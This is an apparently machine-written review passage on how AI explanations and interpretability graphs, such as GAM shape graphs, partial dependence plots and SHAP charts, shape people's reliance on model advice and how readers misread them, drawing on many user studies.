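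Some students saw the AI's probabilities, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues expected this to limit the harm from explanations of wrong advice, but those explanations lowered these students' performance by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 for students who saw a single recommendation. They conclude that showing uncertainty made the harm worse, but the difference of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, students who saw both probabilities and explanations put more on the correct answer (11.6%) than students who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (7.3%) or without one (10.4%). But they put less on it when the AI was right, and over all cases they did slightly worse than students who saw a single recommendation with an explanation (70.4% against 72.1%).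 Without explanations, students did about equally well with either format, so showing the probabilities brought no overall benefit.

Other medical experiments found a less favourable balance between the benefits and harms of explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. If correct explanations had no benefit at all, they could not offset the harm from misleading ones, however accurate the AI was.

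Experience seems to offer some protection. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked laypeople and primary care doctors to diagnose skin conditions from images, with several kinds of AI help. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that written explanations from a language model gave laypeople their largest improvement when the AI was right, about 13%, and their largest decline when it was wrong, about 21%. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation supported bad advice. Starting with the right answer protected Khanna and colleagues' students much less, perhaps because students are less sure of what they know.

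### Crowding out what only the person knows

People often have information that the model lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people use that information less. Their 752 online participants played hiring managers who predicted whether each candidate should be hired. A formula set the correct answers from ratings of education, experience and personality fit, with fit counting most.

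In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both saw only education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have this information. In every round, participants decided once before seeing the AI's recommendation and once after. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a short passage of the AI's reasoning, and a third saw a longer passage. The reasoning appeared word by word, which made it harder to skip.

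| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with AI, person also knows fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups followed the AI less once they had information it lacked, but participants who saw its reasoning reduced their reliance less and gained less from knowing fit. They agreed with the AI about 4 percentage points more often, or just under one extra decision in 20 per person. The longer text was no more persuasive than the short one, which suggests that participants were not simply responding to the number of arguments.

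The smaller gains somewhat overstate the harm from showing reasoning. Each gain is accuracy in the second 20 rounds minus accuracy in the first 20, and Chen and colleagues note that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when both sides had the same information. The groups who saw reasoning therefore started out slightly more accurate, which would have reduced their gain even if they had used personality fit just as well as the other groups. The rise in agreement during the second 20 rounds is more direct evidence of crowding out.

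Making a decision before seeing the AI did not prevent this effect. In the third apartment experiment, however, people who had priced every apartment first were no worse at correcting the model when they could see its weights. The hiring task suggests that a first guess can protect people from overlooking an odd detail but still leave them open to persuasion.

The hiring experiment presented the reasoning as text, and nobody seems to have repeated it with graphs. Shape graphs also cover only the inputs that the model uses, so they could draw attention away from information that only the user has. But the graphs contain no argument for a particular candidate, so they may be less persuasive than a passage that ends in a recommendation.

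### Irrelevant charts and disclosed accuracy

If people believe a model more after seeing an explanation that contains nothing that bears on its quality, the increase is clearly unjustified. Researchers call such explanations "placebic" or "empty". Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested a milder version in which all the information on the screen was true but did not help people see what was wrong with the model.

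Their model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, it was right 93.7% of the time, although predicting that everybody would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. Participants judged eight candidates with one of three displays:

- The basic display gave the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and the name of the university where computer scientists had built the model.
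- The second display added statistics about the model's accuracy.
- The full display also had histograms showing where the candidate stood on each measure, and short profiles of similar candidates with their actual results.

Participants with the full display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. They also reported trusting it more than people with the basic display did. Twelve of the 28 people with the basic display noticed problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

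The experiment had only 83 participants, 27 or 28 in each group, and each person judged eight candidates. The difference in agreement was about one candidate per person. Participants given the added information rated racial fairness higher (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9), but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. The results justify testing the effect on more people, but they give only a rough idea of its size.

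The added material was more relevant to the participants' task than to the model's fairness, because a candidate's grades and the results of similar candidates help predict whether that candidate will pass. Some participants may have agreed with the model more often because this information supported its prediction. That doesn't easily explain why they also trusted the model more, since none of the information showed how the model worked. Correll and colleagues leave open whether the detail reassured people or overwhelmed them, so overload may also have contributed.

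Of the experiments in this section, this one has the display most like a page of model graphs. But its histograms showed the data, whereas a shape graph shows what the model does with the data. A joint shape graph of race and gender would have exposed the problem at once, because it would have been flat for every group except Black men, the only group the model penalised. A designer could still produce the same false reassurance with real model graphs by showing those for harmless inputs and leaving that one out.

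Even just telling people how accurate an aid is can make their decisions worse. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a study in which Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) had more than 600 people without medical training look for cancer in mammogram images. A computer aid marked suspicious areas and was accurate on 33%, 66% or 83% of images, depending on the group. Only some groups knew this figure. At 33% and 66%, people who knew it more often reported cancer where there was none, and they did not miss fewer cancers.

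Kunar and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, which would be strange for an aid that people know to be wrong two times in three. People who know that the aid often fails may instead stop trusting it when it marks nothing, and report cancers on unmarked images. This would raise false alarms even though they relied on the aid less. Comparing false alarms on marked and unmarked images would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment disclosed a percentage but none of the aid's workings, so it is only indirect evidence about model graphs.

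### Explanations of a biased model in the JAMA trial

Supporters of transparent displays often hope that an explanation will expose a faulty model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial in the medical journal JAMA. Clinicians judged nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, using symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They had no AI for the first two cases, AI predictions for the next six, and advice from an imaginary colleague for the last. Some predictions came from systematically biased models, and some clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

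The Hospitalist reported that clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Ordinary predictions with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and Patient Safety Learning's summary of the trial (2023) reports that explanations did not reduce the harm.

This is evidence that explanations failed as a safeguard, but the trial doesn't show that they made the biased predictions more believable. The harm came mainly from the predictions, much as it did among the medical students. The 4.4-point gain comes from comparing clinicians who had both predictions and explanations with clinicians who had neither, so we can't tell from it what the explanations added.

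An image explanation marks the parts of a picture that influenced a prediction. A clinician can use it to reject a prediction only by recognising that those parts have little to do with the disease. Similarly, a user of shape graphs has to know what a sensible curve would look like to recognise an odd one as a warning.

### Reliance beyond the rational amount

Following a model more closely after seeing how it works may be reasonable if its workings match what the person already knows. In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski and colleagues therefore counted as overreliance only the reliance beyond what was rational given each person's prior beliefs.

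The medical-student example shows why the starting belief matters. If the AI is right 73% of the time, a rational student who initially thinks its answer has a 20% chance of being correct should end at 73%, while one who starts at 50% should end at about 92%. Suppose both students end at 84%. The first has relied on the AI too much and the second too little, but they would appear equally reliant in an experiment that recorded only final beliefs.

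The over-reliance that Skirzynski and colleagues found by this standard varied in extent between models that most people would consider equally interpretable. Their experiment with points scores and logical rules suggests one reason. Imagine a dealer's model that gives a car one point each for low mileage, a full service history and a single previous owner, and recommends buying any car with at least two points. The same model can be written as three rules:

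- buy if the car has low mileage and a full service history
- buy if it has low mileage and a single owner
- buy if it has a full service history and a single owner

Both versions recommend the same cars, so a rational person who understood them would rely on them equally, but participants relied more on the points score. Skirzynski and colleagues then made the score look more complicated by replacing its whole numbers with fractional ones. In the dealer's model, the three points might become 1.3, 1.2 and 1.4, with a threshold of 2.4, which would leave every recommendation unchanged. With fractional weights, participants behaved much as they did with the rules.

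The difference in reliance therefore seems to come from how simple the model looks. Simplicity might make a model seem more trustworthy, or it might make the total so easy to calculate that people stop thinking about the car. The fractional weights would weaken both effects, so this result can't distinguish between them. The finding suggests that people might rely more on a smooth shape graph than a jagged one, even when the two models perform equally well, but testing this would need a separate experiment because both displays here used numbers or words.

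### Bar charts, text and SHAP values

The persuasion-weight model relies on the fact that the AI produces its explanation without access to the correct answer, and this is also true of graphs. A GAM's shape graph for age is the same whether the current estimate is good or bad. A bar chart of contributions changes from case to case, but it depends only on the model and the inputs. Graphs might persuade people less than a language model's explanations, because a language model can write a fluent argument tailored to whatever answer it has given.

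*Fool Me Once?* compared written explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses with visual ones that highlighted parts of the image, and found that the written ones led to over-reliance. The two formats contained different information, so the difference may be due to content as well as fluency.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* compared three ways of presenting the same explanation content. Its 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, making a first choice before they saw an AI's suggestion. One group received no explanation. The other three saw how much each fact about the student had counted, as coloured highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

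When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were an estimated 4.9 times as high with the bar chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with text. Highlighting had no clear effect. A chart may persuade people almost as well as text does, but the estimates are very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 20.7 for the bar chart.

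Some of the difference in switching could also come from a change of AI and participants between the study's two rounds. The no-explanation and highlighting groups took part in the first round, and the bar-chart and text groups in the second. In the first round, the researchers chose the AI's suggestions by hand. In the second, they used a real statistical model with the same overall accuracy.

The explanations did not reliably persuade people more often when the AI was right. Among people with experience of AI, those who saw bar charts switched to the AI's answer 53% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 59% of the time when it was wrong and they were right. Among people without such experience, those who saw text switched 77% and 73% of the time in the same two cases. The researchers did not test these differences statistically, and the groups were small. If the figures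 are close to the truth, though, the charts and text made people follow the AI more without helping them to judge when it was right.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, before and after seeing an AI's answer. For each car, 102 of them also saw SHAP values, which showed how a limited number of the car's features had affected the answer, while the other 98 saw no explanation. The AI was normally right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce errors that a person could reasonably spot.

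Matschak and colleagues found that explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Participants who found it more transparent were less likely to abandon a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, once the analysis controlled for their other attitudes. But they also considered the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people with those attitudes were more likely to abandon correct answers. There was no comparable pattern when the AI was right and the participant had started with a wrong answer.

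Seeing the AI as competent is a form of belief in its accuracy, so that part of the result fits persuasion. The part about responsibility fits less well, because someone who thinks the AI will take the blame may check its answers less carefully without believing they are more accurate. Correcting that person's view of the model's accuracy might change little.

However, the experiment randomly assigned only the explanations, and participants rated the AI's transparency, competence and responsibility in a survey after the twelve cars. Those who had often followed the AI may have called it competent to justify their choices, in which case their choices influenced their trust rather than the reverse. To test which influenced the other, an experimenter could show everyone the same SHAP values and vary only what they are told about the AI's record or about who is responsible for mistakes.

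## What the common model graphs mean and how they are misread

Someone who notices every odd detail of a case and trusts the model as much as it deserves can still choose badly by misreading a graph. The obvious interpretation of a line's or bar's height in shape graphs, partial dependence plots and SHAP charts is often wrong. Reading a graph correctly may not be enough either, because the graph can misrepresent the model and the model can be wrong about the world.

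### Shape graphs

A GAM calculates a score for each case by adding one function per input to a baseline $\beta_0$:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p).$$

Each shape graph plots one of these functions, so its height is what that input adds to the score. Software usually shifts each curve so that its average over the training data (the past cases used to fit the model) is zero, and adjusts the baseline to compensate. A height of zero then means the input contributes its average amount.

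When the model estimates a price, the heights on the graph are in dollars. *Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) describes an interactive display of this kind for house prices. One house's quality rating of 8 added $22,295 to its estimate, while another's rating of 6 subtracted $14,340. The two estimates were still close, at $190,606 and $188,620, because the houses' other inputs made up most of the difference.

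When the model estimates the probability $p$ of an event such as death, the score is usually the log-odds of that event:

$$\text{score}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{score}}}.$$

Because the score is in log-odds, it can take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1. The shape graphs show contributions to the score, so their heights are also in log-odds.

### Partial dependence plots

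Many models are not sums of separate curves. In a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, the effect of a car's age on the prediction may depend on its mileage. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced the partial dependence plot, which gives one curve per input for any model.

To find the curve's height at ten years, take every car in the data, change its age to ten, leave its other details alone, and average the model's estimates for these altered cars. *VINE* (2019), a paper on visualising such models, gives the formula for $N$ cases, which for input $j$ at value $v$ amounts to

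$$\text{PD}_j(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat f(v,\,x_{i,-j}),$$

where $\hat f$ is the model and $x_{i,-j}$ stands for all of case $i$'s other inputs. If the data contain three cars and the model values them at £3,000, £5,000 and £7,000 when their age is set to ten, the height is £5,000.

The height of a partial dependence curve is an average estimate, whereas the height of a shape graph is a contribution. For a GAM the two curves have the same shape, because the other inputs add the same average amount at every value $v$. If every shape graph averages zero and the partial dependence curve averages scores, then $\text{PD}_j(v)=\beta_0+f_j(v)$. A GAM consists entirely of its baseline and shape graphs, but adding up the partial dependence curves of a model whose inputs interact does not recover that model's estimates.

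### SHAP values

SHAP values divide up the difference between one estimate and the average estimate. For a linear model, the value for input $j$ is its weight times the input's distance from its average:

$$\phi_j=w_j(x_j-\bar x_j).$$

The car buyer's table of weights started at £16,000 and took off £800 per year of age and £50 per thousand miles. Suppose the average car on the site is 4.375 years old and has done 70,000 miles, which gives an average estimate of £9,000. Her car is five years old with 40,000 miles, so its values are

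$$\phi_{\text{age}}=-800\times(5-4.375)=-500,\qquad \phi_{\text{mileage}}=-50\times(40-70)=+1{,}500.$$

The bars add up to the £1,000 by which her car's estimate exceeds the average. The mileage bar is positive because her car has 30,000 fewer miles than average, even though each mile lowers the estimate.

For a GAM, the SHAP value of an input is the height of its centred shape graph at the case's value for that input. For a model with interactions, SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. It then averages each input's changes over every possible order. The formulas for linear models and GAMs hold for the version of SHAP that fills in hidden inputs without regard to those already revealed.

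### Log-odds and probabilities

Suppose a symptom has a height of +0.8 on a log-odds graph. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.23, for every patient. The change in probability depends on where the patient started:

| Risk without the symptom | Odds | Odds × 2.23 | Risk with the symptom | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 20% | 10 |
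| 50% | 1.00 | 2.23 | 69% | 19 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 20.0 | 95% | 5 |

A doctor who reads 0.8 as "80% risk" will badly overestimate the danger to most patients. A subtler mistake is to assume that equal heights on the graph mean equal changes in risk. Suppose a scarce drug cancels the symptom's effect. It would save about 19 lives per hundred patients at 69% risk, but only 10 per hundred at 20% risk. A doctor who sees +0.8 on both charts might share the drug equally between the two groups.

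Even specialists can make mistakes when converting log-odds. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted GAMs with some added two-input terms to predict death from pneumonia and readmission to hospital within 30 days. For one patient, the six largest contributions to readmission risk total just over 1.5 in log-odds. The paper says these six triple the odds, but they multiply them by more than four. That raises the risk from the baseline of about 9% to about 31%, while the model's full prediction for this patient was 93%. The rest of the increase came from smaller contributions that the chart left out.

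### Height, axes and reference group

Readers can easily mistake the height of one curve for the prediction itself. In the pneumonia model, the age curve is at about −0.27 for patients under 50, which lowers a baseline risk of 10% to about 8%. But a very high fever and very low blood pressure can each add a full point to the score. A 40-year-old with both would have a predicted risk of about 39% if nothing else changed the score. A doctor who mistook the low point on the age graph for a low overall risk might send this patient home.

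Zero causes similar confusion. On one curve it means an average contribution, but a total score of zero means a 50% risk of death.

Readers also compare curves by eye, which works only if the axes match. Caruana and colleagues' age curve for pneumonia rises by about 0.6 between the under-50s and people in their late eighties, nearly doubling the odds of death. Their age curve for readmission spans only about 0.07 from newborns to people over 90, which changes the odds by 7%. The two curves look about equally important because the first axis runs from −0.4 to 0.6 and the second from −0.06 to 0.06. A hospital manager who missed the difference might choose patients for follow-up calls by age. Previous admissions matter far more in the readmission model. For example, one patient's 40 earlier inpatient visits added 0.31 to the score.

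Putting every graph on a common axis prevents this mistake but flattens the smaller curves until their shape disappears. Hohman and colleagues therefore let users switch between common and separate axes.

A height or bar also depends on which group the average comes from. Suppose the car site's average mileage is 70,000 because it lists many former taxis, while privately owned cars average only 30,000. Compared with all the cars, the buyer's car gets +£1,500 for its mileage. Compared with private cars alone, the same weight gives $-50\times(40-30)$, or −£500. If she is choosing among private cars and forgets that the chart includes taxis, she may pay extra for "low" mileage that is above average for private cars.

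Differences between points on a single curve don't have this problem. The model's predicted price for a five-year-old car is £800 higher than for an otherwise identical six-year-old one, whatever the reference group. Showing these differences directly gives readers less to misread.

### The asthma and pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted their model to data on 14,199 patients from that project.

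The pattern was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The graph correctly shows their risk under the care they received, but the hospital's decision depends on a different quantity:

$$\Pr(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, usual care})\quad\text{versus}\quad\Pr(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, sent home}).$$

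The model estimates patients' risk given the treatment they received. A hospital that mistook this for their risk without treatment would send asthmatic patients home, taking away the care that had kept their risk low.

Whether the graph misleads depends on the question it is used to answer. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the original model works well for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die if doctors keep treating them as before, which the model estimates.

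The transparent model also made the danger easier to find. If the unrepaired model had been presented as a black box, users would have received the same dangerous advice without seeing why. The researchers in the 1990s rejected a more accurate neural network because they couldn't see what else it might have learned. With a GAM, an expert can remove or redraw the asthma term.

Readers can make similar mistakes with other parts of the model. It predicted a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen (a marker of kidney function) had not been measured, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. A reader could wrongly conclude that skipping the test makes patients safer.

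Absurd patterns at least make people suspicious. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, so they knew the true effect of every input. SHAP plots of their model suggested that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and that those offered larger discounts were less likely to. These patterns appeared because keen customers reported more bugs and got smaller discounts. Reporting a bug actually had no effect on renewal, and discounts slightly increased it. A manager who read the discount plot as showing cause and effect would cut discounts and lose customers.

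The same model also linked higher advertising spending to more renewals, although the advertising actually had no effect on them. The company had spent more on customers who used the product heavily or had recently received an upgrade, and these customers were more likely to renew anyway. This pattern is perhaps the most dangerous of the three because it matches what most managers would expect, so nothing about it looks wrong to them.

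A partial dependence plot can show an input's average causal effect if the model performs well and its other inputs are the right ones to adjust for (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020, *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*). Dillon and colleagues' model got the effect of the economy about right because, in their simulation, the economy was unrelated to the other causes of renewal. A user can't tell from the plot whether these conditions hold.

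### Small bars and shared credit

A small bar can belong to an important input if another input carries the same information. Suppose the car site records mileage twice, once from the odometer and once from an inspection certificate, and the two figures always agree. The model needs a total weight of −£50 per thousand miles, but it can split this weight in any way without changing a single estimate:

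| Weight on odometer | Weight on certificate | Odometer bar | Certificate bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0 | +£1,500 | £0 |
| −25 | −25 | +£750 | +£750 |
| −80 | +30 | +£2,400 | −£900 |

With the even split, a £1,000 bar for service history would be longer than either mileage bar, so the buyer might check the service records and neglect the mileage, which affects the estimate more.

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) lists redundant inputs among the common problems that data scientists face, and many data scientists miss them when reading model graphs. Drawing a single bar for two redundant inputs would help. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) offers another aid. A user selects part of a curve, and the display ranks the other inputs by how unusual their values are among the selected cases. Selecting the highest-quality houses in one dataset showed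 that they also tended to be newer and to have larger garages.

Some versions of SHAP account for these relationships by filling in the hidden inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. As Molnar and colleagues point out, such methods can credit an input that the model never uses. If a lender's model uses postcode but not ethnicity, the chart could still show a bar for ethnicity because the two are related. An auditor might wrongly conclude that the lender had entered ethnicity into the model. In a chart from a version that ignores these relationships, the bar would be zero, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the model treats ethnic groups alike.

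### Curves with little or no data behind them

Software draws a curve across the whole axis, even where there are few cases. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk appears to fall after age 100. Caruana and colleagues suspect the drop isn't real, because very few patients were 95 or older and the error bars are wide enough that the risk could be constant. A doctor who trusted the curve might judge a 102-year-old to be at lower risk than a 95-year-old.

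The heart-rate graph has a larger gap. No patient in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff treated these rates as normal and entered zero. The line still crosses the gap, so if a doctor enters a measured rate of 100, the model adds a contribution that isn't based on any patients. An entry of zero would match the training data.

Partial dependence plots can also mislead because they can average over unrealistic cases. Setting every car's age to one year, for example, produces one-year-old cars with 150,000 miles. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, notes that a model has never been trained on such combinations and is unlikely to be used on them. Its estimates for them may be far off, yet they count as much in the average as estimates for realistic cars. A dealer who uses the curve to decide how much more to pay for newer stock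 could therefore overpay.

A shape graph involves no such averaging, but a GAM can still make poor predictions for unusual combinations of features. The simple model in the apartment experiments added the full amount for each bathroom, even for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms.

Hohman and colleagues put a histogram of the data below each shape graph so users can see where cases are scarce. These histograms wouldn't reveal an unusual combination of two common values, because that would require a plot of both inputs together. Noise in a curve also tempts people to choose the value at its peak, which makes their estimates too optimistic.

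### Different curves from the same data

Two equally accurate GAMs can have very different shape graphs. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared several fitting algorithms on ten datasets and measured their accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who experienced the predicted event than to a random person who didn't. The average AUCs of four leading algorithms ranged only from 86.4% to 86.6%.

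One dataset covered 6,172 defendants in Florida, and the models predicted who would reoffend. Three algorithms had AUCs between 74.2% and 74.5%, but disagreed about two of the six inputs:

| Algorithm | Race | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Spline (fits smooth curves) | Clear differences between groups | Risk rises strongly |
| FLAM (penalises changes in height) | Clear differences between groups | No effect |
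| EBM-BF (repeatedly picks the most informative input) | Almost no effect | – |

An official who saw only the EBM-BF graphs might conclude that the data contained no racial bias, and one who saw only the spline graphs might recommend detaining people because of a long stay, even though both had read their graphs correctly.

Such disagreements can persist because they have little effect on overall accuracy. Few defendants had very long stays, so a curve could be badly wrong for those stays without affecting many predictions, and Chang and colleagues warn that splines extrapolate too confidently where data are scarce. Inputs correlated with race can carry much of the same information as race itself. When the researchers removed race from a model, overall prediction error rose by only 0.1%. The error for Asian defendants rose by 6%, but there were only 31 of them, so that figure is very uncertain.

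Sharp bends in a curve are just as hard to interpret. In data on intensive-care patients, algorithms based on decision trees detected dips in the risk of death near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers. If so, treatment lowers the risk, as in the asthma pattern, and a doctor who withheld treatment from a patient at 201 because the risk looked lower than at 199 would remove the cause of the lower risk.

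In a simulation in the same paper, the researchers kept the patients' real inputs but generated new outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve. The tree-based algorithms still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175, so some of the dips in the graphs of the real data may come from the algorithm.

Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs overall, partly because they can pick up sudden changes that splines smooth away. But the advantage of tree-based GAMs depends on the test. One test scored how well each algorithm recovered known curves in its worst case, on a scale from 0 to 100. FLAM did best with 54, while EBM, the standard tree-based method, averaged 38 and splines averaged 35.

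Caruana and colleagues calculated their error bars by refitting the same algorithm to 100 resampled versions of the data. Bars of this kind show how much the curve depends on which patients happened to be in the data, but not how it would differ under another algorithm, so readers cannot use them to decide which algorithm's curve to believe. A designer could overlay curves from several algorithms, but the display would be busier.

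### Reader, graph and model

A bad choice made with a graph can come from the reader's misunderstanding of the graph, the graph's misrepresentation of the model, or the model's error about the world. A simulation by Molnar and colleagues helps to separate these faults. They generated outcomes from three inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, with the rule

$$Y=3X_1-6X_2+12X_2\cdot\mathbf 1(X_3\ge 0)+\text{noise},$$

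where $\mathbf 1(X_3\ge 0)$ is 1 if $X_3$ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Raising $X_2$ by one unit lowers $Y$ by 6 when $X_3$ is negative and raises it by 6 otherwise. The two cases are equally common, so the average effect is zero.

Molnar and colleagues fitted a random forest in which increasing $X_2$ raised the prediction for some cases and lowered it for others, but the partial dependence plot for $X_2$ was almost flat. Someone who relied on the plot would ignore an input that strongly affects the model's predictions. Here the graph misrepresents the model. One fix is to draw a separate curve for each case, which shows some rising and others falling.

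A GAM without two-input terms, fitted to the same data, would also have a nearly flat curve for $X_2$. The graph would accurately show that the model ignores $X_2$, but the model itself would be wrong. The way to fix this would be to add a term for $X_2$ and $X_3$ together, not to redraw the graph.

Each fault calls for its own check:

| Fault | Example | How to check | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
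| The reader misunderstands the graph | Taking +0.8 as the same rise in risk for everyone | Ask the reader to work out the model's prediction for a new case | Probabilities on the axis, or training |
| The graph misrepresents the model | A flat average that hides opposite effects | Change the input in real cases and watch the predictions | Separate curves for different cases |
| The model is wrong about the world | A drop in risk above age 100 | Compare predictions with outcomes in new data | Refitting or editing the model |

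Replacing the graphs with a black-box display would prevent the first two faults, but the model's errors would remain and users would lose a chance to notice them.

The asthma pattern could pass all three checks. A doctor could use an accurate graph to calculate the model's predictions correctly, and those predictions would match new outcomes as long as hospitals kept sending asthmatic patients to intensive care. But it would be a mistake to read the graph as showing the risk of sending these patients home, and noticing this requires knowing how hospitals treat them.

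## Studies of how well people read model graphs

Several studies have tested how often people misread model graphs. Data scientists and members of the public both overestimated how well they understood the graphs. Few of these studies recorded real decisions, so most of the evidence that misreading leads to bad decisions is indirect.

### Data scientists and planted errors

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted examples of these problems in US census data from 1994. A model used the data to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists then explored the data and the model, six with GAM graphs and five with SHAP charts. All eleven had a printed tutorial.

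For one of the planted problems, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This change imitates a common way of filling in missing values and produced a spike at 38 in the model's predictions. Participants got credit for noticing a problem if they expressed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing.

| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
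|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not describe the present | 10 |
| A few wrong predictions can't show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages filled in as 38 | 4 |
| Education recorded as two separate inputs | 3 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer entered under three names | 1 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, although the counts in the table give 2.6. This average overstates how well they read the graphs, because the two problems that most people noticed require general statistical sense more than graph reading. Participants caught the other four only 11 of 44 possible times. Yet they rated their own understanding of the graphs 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant accepted the spike at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

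Everyone in this study had graphs, so it can't show whether people would have noticed more or fewer problems without them.

### The score axis and the scrambled names

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models, and asked what the axes of each graph represented. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on charts of a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for graphs of a single input and for charts ranking all the inputs. About half misunderstood the axis completely, many of them thinking the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual income group.

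These percentages probably leave out some participants, since no whole number of people out of 197 comes to 1.9%. The paper doesn't give the number of answers behind them. Defining an axis in writing is harder than using it, so someone may see correctly that age raised a prediction more than education did without being able to say what a "score" is.

The survey also tested whether people would notice an absurd graph. For about half the participants, the researchers scrambled the names of the inputs so that the least influential appeared to matter most and vice versa. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did and were not significantly more likely to voice suspicions. About two thirds of all participants gave the model a favourable deployment rating.

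Having graphs may have reassured people regardless of what the graphs showed, and some of their comments support this. But others relied on the model's performance figures. Scrambling the names changed the graphs but not the model's accuracy, so these people had some reason not to lower their ratings. The rating was also only a survey answer, and participants faced no consequences for rating a bad model highly.

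Participants who read the graphs more accurately gave lower deployment ratings, even after the analysis controlled for their experience and confidence. This suggests that misreading may help keep trust in a flawed model high. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and naturally cautious people may both read more carefully and hesitate to deploy.

### Practitioners with and without ready-made graphs

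In a later experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a model of the same census data, again with planted errors. They added a group without ready-made graphs, which used an ordinary programming notebook. The other groups had GAM graphs, SHAP charts, or an interactive tool based on one of these.

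| Group | Correct answers | Time taken, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in graphs | 59% | 20 |
| GAM graphs | 44% | 4 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 5 |
| Interactive tool with a GAM | 41% | 3 |
| Interactive tool with SHAP values | 42% | 5 |

The researchers explain the result by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. They had written some answer options to look plausible at a glance, and a few of these were also correct. People with GAM graphs or SHAP charts chose such options 56% of the time, compared with 39% for people without built-in graphs. Interactive tools did not help, although the researchers had expected them to make people think harder. Participants found them tiring and confusing.

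The first group may have done better because of the work they had to do, so the experiment does not show that graphs are worse than no information. People in that group could make their own graphs and, for one question, open a hint containing the same kind of chart that the other groups saw. They also wrote code and read documentation far more often than the others. Someone choosing a car with a black-box display can't explore the model this way, so hiding the graphs from her would not necessarily improve her understanding.

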